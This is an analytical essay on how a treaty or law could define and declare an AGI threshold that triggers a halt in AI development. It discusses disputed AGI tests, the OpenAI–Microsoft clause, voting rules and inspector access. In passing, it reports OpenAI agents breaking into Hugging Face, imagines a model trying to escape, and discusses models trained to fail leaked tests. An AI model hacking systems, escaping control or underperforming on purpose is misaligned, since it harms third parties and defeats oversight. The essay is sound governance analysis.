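Marcus's recent comments are more mixed than his reputation suggests. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by the forum user gleem, quotes him saying that reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance". However, he told Huang that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), written in November, is mainly about unreliable models and companies that may never earn back what they spend. Those are good reasons not to buy shares, but an unprofitable company can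 still build a dangerous system.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, says AGI is near but not here. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes an "Einstein Test" for it. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same position from the company two weeks after Astra's release. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. Earlier in 2026, he had expected it in three to five.

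Reports of that test differ. Kanchwala describes a system that learns only what people knew by 1911 and must then work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) puts the cut-off before 1901 and has the system work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Either version would be a poor trigger, partly because nearly every human would fail it. Inspectors also couldn't apply it to Astra, whose training data presumably covers relativity, so someone would have to train a new model on old books. If that model failed, nobody would know whether it lacked ability or just had too little training text.

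The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the question of whether AGI has arrived. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability brings sudden effects, because effects depend on how people adopt the technology, which usually takes decades. They expect nothing from AGI like the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. Investors have behaved as if they agreed. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that they barely reacted to Huang's announcement, although economists would expect the prospect of explosive growth to raise real interest rates. People who thought they would soon be much richer would save less and borrow more.

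The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals and law firms but much weaker for AI research, where a company can start using a model the day it builds it. Scher and colleagues worry about the use of AI in AI research, and a halt meant to address that can't be delayed until the rest of the economy adopts AI.

### Same systems, different answers

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd compared AI with four prominent definitions of AGI and found that it met none. He was writing before Astra, so some of the gaps he listed, such as work lasting more than a couple of days, have since narrowed. The table adds the standards of people who reached other conclusions.

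| Standard | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's first stage | Its own criteria | Met in September 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues' first two levels | An individual person | Met by early 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult at each task | Not met, according to Todd |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | A well-educated adult | Not met, according to Todd's essay |
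| Geoffrey Hinton's "nearly all" cognitive tasks | Humans | Not met, on the same account |
| OpenAI's charter | People doing most paid work | Not met, on the same account |
| Hassabis's Einstein Test | Einstein | Not met |

Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare a system with one person or with a different specialist at each task. Chen and colleagues choose one person, and point out that nobody can do everything. Todd answers that employers hire specialists rather than random people, so beating a random person isn't very interesting. Both comparisons make sense, but specialists are probably the better choice for deciding when to halt development, because the feared system would compete with all of them at once.

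In 2023, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. Marcus (2023) disputed this in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Hassabis's latest forecast puts AGI's arrival in 2028 or 2029. A treaty that required a halt at "AGI" without defining the term could therefore trigger one at any point over about five years, depending on whose interpretation its members accepted.

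### Tests that moved

People have revised their tests for machine intelligence for decades. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 match by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't discuss poetry or play draughts.

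Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine taking what is now called the Turing test would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London that it was human. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the chatbot as a system that exploited the judges' gullibility.

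Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter version in 2025. Each questioner chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then had to pick the person. Questioners picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that many of them were not very good at telling people from machines.

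The ARC-AGI puzzles show a test being replaced on purpose. François Chollet designed them to be easy for people and hard for AI.

| Version | Released | High score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 84.6% (Gemini Deep Think, early 2026) | Under a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 6 months |

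A forum thread started by intenex quotes Chollet as saying he expected the third version of the test to last about a year. Alberto notes that Astra had effectively saturated it before the fourth version was ready. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the test covers only one part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

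Forecasters have tried to prevent arguments over whether AGI has arrived by fixing the criteria in advance. Since 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus has asked when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI. A single system must pass a Turing test good enough for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, reach set scores on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and explore every room of an old video game. These criteria have not changed, but two of them are now hard to apply. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. The exam condition allows fewer than ten past papers in the training data, which is very hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet. People could therefore still disagree about whether a system had met the criteria, even if it had every ability the question was meant to detect.

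### Why people move the line

People sometimes change a test because a machine passed it without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Chess is the clearest case. Hofstadter had a reason to think chess required general intelligence, but he changed his mind after Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Anyone could confirm that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence by giving it another task.

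Others raise the standard for AGI to avoid concluding that it has arrived. Chen and colleagues suspect critics who confuse general intelligence with superintelligence of doing this, and Forrester makes the same charge against Marcus. Marcus's bets give the charge some support. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet about AGI by 2029, and supporters raised the stake to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). AI had to manage three of five tasks, including following a film, answering questions about a novel and turning mathematical proofs into a form computers can check. Later Marcus and Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet at 10:1 odds that requires eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the ten are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery, so AI has to do at least one of them. A system that could do only the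 film, novel and proof tasks would win the first bet for Musk but lose the second for Brundage.

A Nobel-worthy discovery is not a test of human-level ability, even though Marcus could fairly say that he set both standards before anyone had met them and that a bet with a different person can have different terms. The second bet also drew on essays he had already published.

People can also lower the threshold for AGI, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that some have done so as the commercial incentives grew. Huang praised a model that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 of his company's chips. Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Forrester ends its announcement by offering clients the full report and a guidance session. For political reasons, the White House uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which lowers the threshold for a related term almost as far as possible.

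When a machine passes a test for AGI and someone proposes a harder one, it helps to check whether the objection was on record before the machine passed and whether ordinary people could pass the new test. These checks are more useful than looking for motives, which people rarely admit and which don't settle whether a claim is true. Chollet does well on both checks. When o3 beat the first version of his test, he said AGI would have arrived only once nobody could invent tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, and his later versions follow from that. The Einstein Test passes the first check but fails the second. If someone lowers the definition of AGI instead, the check is whether it still excludes systems that everyone agrees are not AGI. "AGI for certain tasks" fails this check because it would include a chess program.

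### When the line is already behind you

Suppose the United States and China had signed a treaty in August 2026 that required a halt when any company reached AGI. On 3 September the Chinese delegation could have quoted OpenAI's own president as evidence that this had happened, and the Americans could have quoted Hassabis and Todd in reply. If the parties had ignored the claim, the trigger would have stopped working, and a government that later said the line had really been crossed would have sounded like Huang did in September. If they had accepted it, they would have had to stop at once, without the warning period that a good trigger provides.

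Axios points out that in the United States, Sanders announced the superintelligence ban on the day OpenAI released Astra. The bill summary published that day also covered systems that only match people, so anyone who believed Brockman could have argued that Astra was already superintelligent under it and that the bill would ban a product about to reach ordinary subscribers.

Whether each side says AGI has arrived would depend on the consequences of saying so. A company that announces AGI gains publicity if nothing follows, but loses its business if the announcement triggers a halt. Brockman made his remark after the contractual consequence had gone, so it is weak evidence of what he would tell an inspector. A state that is behind has reason to say the leader has crossed the threshold, and to change its position once it catches up. Campaigners for a halt gain urgency by saying AGI is here,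 but Todd warns that this also makes AGI sound harmless, because people will ask why so little has changed.

Todd prefers to drop the term "AGI" and name specific abilities, such as automating a company's coding or its AI research. This helps because claiming to have reached AGI would have no effect under a treaty that doesn't mention it. Companies and governments would still argue about what counts as "automating", but automation is something they could measure.

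### Fixing the line, and changing it

A treaty can begin by listing existing systems that fall below its AGI threshold. An annex might name GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and state that neither meets the definition. Later public claims that AGI has arrived would then have no legal effect on those models. If the delegations can't agree on which systems to list, they will learn before signing that the definition doesn't work. The list should cover each model as inspectors tested it, with its tools and computing budget, because the same model could meet the definition if given better tools.

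Writing criteria in advance prevents the crudest changes to them, but it can leave a lot of room for judgment in scoring. Forrester had published its standard a year earlier, yet it described Astra as just over the threshold on two of the three criteria and accepted unreliable collaboration as enough for the third. The criteria therefore need pass marks and a rule for systems that meet only some of them.

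A treaty that uses a test as its trigger also has to name a dated version of the test. If it halted development when a system scored 85% on "ARC-AGI", it would have taken effect in December 2024 under the first version and in September 2026 under the third. The treaty would also have to specify the computing budget and the software used with the model, because changing either can move a score past 85%. On the first version, o3 scored 75.7% within a spending limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. On the third, Forrester gives Astra's score as 62.7% with the test organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved the model's memory.

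The test versions have also been becoming obsolete faster than governments negotiate. Any agreement therefore needs a rule for replacing them, but the parties could use that rule to postpone a halt whenever a system gets close to the threshold. At the recent pace, time horizons would grow about tenfold during each one-year postponement.

One possible rule would keep the old threshold in force until both sides adopt a new one, and apply the new one only to models that start training afterwards. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to stop, but would get 90 days (an invented figure) to show that the result was a false positive. It would have to name the missing ability and produce a test of it that most ordinary people pass and the model fails. Deep Blue's owners could have done this easily. A company that merely disliked the result would find it harder, but these systems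 are so uneven that it might well find something. The treaty should therefore also require the missing ability to matter to the danger, so that failing to count coffee mugs in a picture, for example, wouldn't be enough.

What happens to the old threshold in a deadlock matters as much as the procedure for revising it. If it stays in force, the country that is behind can refuse every revision and hold the leader to a standard that has become too low. If it expires, the leader can refuse to renew it and continue development. Anyone who thinks missing AGI is much worse than declaring it too early should prefer that the threshold stay in force, but the country with the best AI would probably ask for it to expire.

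## Who declares that the line has been crossed

A trigger has no effect until someone with authority declares that a system has met it. Even a precise definition can fail if the only body entitled to apply it would lose money by doing so, while a vague one can work if both sides trust whoever applies it. OpenAI has made two promises that depended on AGI, one to Microsoft and one to the public, and in both cases OpenAI itself was largely responsible for judging whether the condition had been met.

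### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. OpenAI later wrote on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI.

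This gave OpenAI's board a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would take the company's best technology away from Microsoft. The arrangement also relied on a board that proved insecure. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days after employees and investors objected. A largely new board then held the power to declare AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly limited the power to declare AGI by setting a profit threshold. Willison quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The threshold protected Microsoft from an early declaration, but it was based on those entitlements and had little to do with intelligence. Someone would also have had to judge whether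 a system could earn that much before it had done so.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, so it had less to lose from an AGI declaration than before.

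The expert panel could reject a false declaration, but the published terms gave it no power to declare AGI if OpenAI did not. That suited a contract under which OpenAI gained by declaring AGI, but a developer would lose by making a declaration that triggered a halt, so a panel that had to wait for one might never rule. The news analysis *OpenAI has an AGI problem* also raised the question of who would choose the experts.

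The panel apparently never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. According to OpenAI (2026), they agreed in April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead. Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, but by then the payments no longer depended on whether it had.

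Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a board decision, a profit figure and a panel before choosing a date. Governments could also choose a date, but it would apply regardless of how capable AI had become by then.

### The promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a commitment closer to a halt. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would agree the details separately with each project, but it gives as a typical trigger a rival that is more likely than not to succeed within two years.

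The promise improves on the Microsoft clause by allowing some lead time, since it would apply up to two years before AGI. But OpenAI would have to judge how close a rival was, probably without seeing its unreleased models, and whether the rival shared its values and took safety seriously. A company that wanted to keep competing could decide that the rival fell short on any of these points.

The events of 2026 show how easily OpenAI could avoid its promise. Hassabis's forecast that AGI is two to three years away would put Google DeepMind just short of the Charter's example. OpenAI could wait for him to shorten his forecast, or decide that Google was not safety-conscious enough. Brockman's view would make avoiding the promise even simpler, because if OpenAI already has AGI, no other project can get there first and the promise can never apply.

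It isn't clear that OpenAI still considers itself bound by its Charter's promise to step aside. In April 2026 its chief executive published new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Euronews (2026) noted that they no longer included stepping aside. Instead, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Altman names no trigger for this and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop. Yet the Charter was still on the company's website in June, and it still contained the promise.

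Companies do sometimes rule against themselves. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, the first OpenAI model to do so. In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and it released the model two days later. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company also paused parts of its development of new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Self-judgement seems to work tolerably when the penalty is a delay or extra work that the company controls. Neither case is much evidence of what a company would do if an honest judgement meant stopping for years.

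Some of the people who judge whether the line has been crossed don't want that job. Curi and colleagues describe executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, replied that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. This improves on the Charter by putting the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to decide what is sufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies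 to agree on the limits. If the same companies also judged the safeguards, the rule would have the same weakness as the Charter. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

### A joint council or a national department

The two most detailed proposals for a halt both take the decision away from companies. Scher and colleagues would give day-to-day decisions to a technical body run by a Director-General. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee that body. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

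Under these vetoes, disagreement between the two governments blocks both the largest training runs and smaller monitored ones. The draft's ban on the largest runs stays in place unless both governments agree to change it, and the smaller runs need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present.

Elsewhere, disagreement favours the developer. The veto in Article III covers the technical body's decisions in general, which, read literally, would let the US government cancel an order to pause an American company's training run. A better draft would exempt pause orders from the veto, at least until inspectors had finished testing.

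The Director-General can also immediately tighten the limits on compute, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and permitted research if waiting would create a security risk. These changes expire after thirty days unless the council approves them. In the earlier lead-time budget, disputing a result and deciding what to do took one month in the quick case and five in the slow one, so many emergency changes would expire while governments were still arguing. Article III doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue a change after it expires.

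The Director-General would be fairly independent at first. The term is four years, and because recall needs consensus, neither government could remove the Director-General alone. But a second term also needs consensus, so a Director-General who wanted one would have a reason not to upset either government as the first term ran out.

Sanders and Casar would give the job of declaring that the line has been crossed to a cabinet-level department of the US government, which would monitor leading AI systems from development onwards. One department can act faster than two governments that have to agree. But the president can dismiss the department's secretary, and the current administration opposes stopping. Curi and colleagues quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September, "We can't pause."

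The department would have an advisory board of AI experts, but the summary gives the board no power to overrule the secretary. Congress could easily strengthen the board by requiring it to publish its verdict on each system, so that a secretary who disagreed would have to explain why in public.

The bill also requires more proof for some actions than for others. During the temporary pause, the government doesn't need to show that any particular model is dangerous. But to imprison someone for building superintelligence, prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal court. A department might therefore be confident enough to order a company to stop and still lose the prosecution.

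China would have no reason to accept this department's verdict on a Chinese system, or its assurance that an American one was safe. A national body can enforce a halt at home, but two rival countries that want to stop together need a way to combine their verdicts.

### Votes, vetoes and the burden of proof

Suppose a system has crossed the line, and each of two rival governments would independently concede this with probability 0.6. The chance of a halt is 0.6² = 36% if both must concede, and 1 − 0.4² = 84% if either is enough. Changing the voting rule would more than double the chance of a halt, even with the same governments, evidence and definition.

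Under a reversed burden of proof, development stops unless both governments agree that the system has not crossed the line. If each must answer yes or no, this rule is the same as letting either government trigger the halt. Both deny the crossing 0.4² = 16% of the time, and development stops in the other 84%.

Reversing the burden matters when a government can avoid answering, for example by asking for more tests, disputing the inspectors' access or postponing the meeting. If a halt needs two declarations, stalling prevents it as effectively as a denial. Under the reversed burden, development stays stopped during the delay, so a government that wants it to continue has a reason to produce evidence quickly.

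The table adds a third answer, "no verdict", and includes systems that haven't crossed the line. All the probabilities are invented. If a system has crossed the line, each government says "crossed" with probability 0.6, says "not crossed" with probability 0.2, and gives no verdict with probability 0.2. If it hasn't, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Rule | Halt if the system has crossed | Halt if it hasn't |
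|---|---|---|
| Stop if both say "crossed" | 36% | 1% |
| Stop if either says "crossed" | 84% | 19% |
| Stop unless both say "not crossed" | 96% | 51% |
| Stop if two of three say "crossed", with an expert panel as third voter | 79% | 3% |

Reversing the burden catches nearly everything it should, but it also stops about half of the permitted systems, mostly because one government or the other hasn't answered. That might be tolerable for a few very large training runs a year but not for every new product, so there is good reason to apply the reversed burden only above a compute limit.

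The last row assumes that the panel gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently of the governments. Under that assumption, the rule catches almost as many dangerous systems as the "either" rule, with about a seventh of the false alarms. If the owner's government always denied a crossing and the rival always alleged one, the panel would decide every case alone. Both governments would then care a lot about who was on it, so they should appoint its members before any dispute, for fixed terms, with no power to recall them individually.

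Real governments would not be equally willing to declare a crossing. Suppose the system's owner concedes a real crossing with probability 0.2 and its rival is certain to allege one. The average is still 0.6, but requiring both verdicts produces a halt only 20% of the time, while accepting either produces one every time. If the verdicts are independent, requiring both works best for any given average when the two governments are equally willing, so the 36% figure is optimistic.

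A rule that lets either government declare a crossing has the opposite problem, since a government that is behind could allege one whenever its rival built a capable model. A halt that binds everyone makes this less tempting, because the accuser has to stop too, but the accuser gives up less if its own models are worse.

Shared evidence makes the choice of voting rule less important. If both governments trusted the same tests so completely that they always reached the same verdict, but still conceded 60% of real crossings, a halt would follow 60% of the time whether the rule required one vote or two. A clearer definition helps more. If it raised each government's chance of conceding a real crossing to 95%, and they judged independently, a rule requiring both votes would trigger a halt about 90% of the time. With a vague definition, whether a halt happens depends mostly on the voting rule.

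### Getting at the system and guarding the tests

A body that can see only released models will often judge the wrong ones. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI revealed five days after releasing Astra that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A week after Astra's release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared it with researchers' proposed tests, but the paper relied on publicly available evidence, so it could not assess the stronger model.

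Voluntary access is unreliable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies drafted contracts to test each other's models before the deal collapsed. Both are American companies under the same laws, and both say they are worried about safety. An American and a Chinese laboratory would have even more to hide from each other.

Scher and colleagues would make access compulsory. Developers would have to show inspectors all training code and data before a monitored run, and hand over saved versions of the model on request, including the final one. To limit theft, inspectors would work under supervision, the system would log what they looked at, and they could not take storage devices or data out of the building. The technical body could refuse to permit a run if the developer didn't give it enough access. For existing models, a capability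 trigger could extend the earlier rule on withheld evidence, so that refusing access counts as crossing the line.

The tests also need protection. If each government wrote half of them, as suggested earlier for time horizons, it could store its half encrypted in the joint data centre and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint with the panel. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters a word of the file. Neither government could then rewrite its questions undetected after seeing how a model performed. The panel could publish the questions once inspectors had used them, so that outsiders could check the scoring.

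This would not stop a government from leaking its own half to its own companies, which could train their models to fail those questions. Comparing scores on the two halves would help reveal the leak. Suppose an American model scores 40% on the American questions and 70% on the Chinese ones, while other models score about the same on both. The most likely explanation is that someone leaked the American half, and inspectors should use the 70% score.

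### Appeals and lifting a mistaken halt

The old Microsoft arrangement also shows why there must be a way to appeal a declaration. In a 2023 hypothetical that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's investors being dismissed with a cheque for their capped return and "no legal recourse". A government would not accept having no recourse if its leading industry had to close.

An appeal should go to people who took no part in the first decision, and they should use new tests, because repeating the old ones would mostly repeat their errors. Development would stay stopped during the appeal. To keep the appeal body from delaying indefinitely, the halt could lapse if the body missed a deadline of, say, 90 days through its own fault. If the developer caused the delay by withholding the model, the deadline would be extended.

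The veto problem also arises in reverse when lifting a halt: if both governments must agree, either can keep the halt in place. Suppose the alarm was false, and each government would independently agree to lift the halt with probability 0.6 at any given review. Both would agree 36% of the time, so lifting the halt would take about 2.8 reviews on average. With a review every three months, a mistaken halt would last more than eight months on average. It would probably last longer, since a government that refuses for strategic reasons at one review is likely to refuse again at the next.

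Halts that expire unless both governments renew them, like the emergency limits in the MIRI draft, would be worse. With the same probabilities, a correct halt would have a 64% chance of lapsing at its first renewal. The expert panel could decide instead, and the halt would continue unless a majority of the panel found that the original result was wrong. Negotiators would have to ensure that neither government could veto that finding.

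Sanders and Casar would have their department supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but nobody could undo this after a false alarm. During a halt, inspectors could instead keep the model sealed and switched off until the time for appeal ran out, although a spy could steal the stored copy. If the model had already tried to escape, destroying it at once would probably be worth the risk of a mistake.

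If the panel lifts a halt, the governments could compensate the developer from a common fund. Compensation would make false alarms expensive for both governments, including the one that raised the alarm, and might make companies less determined to hide their results. Inspectors would also have to correct the faulty test before anyone resumed training, since otherwise it would probably trigger a halt on the next model too.
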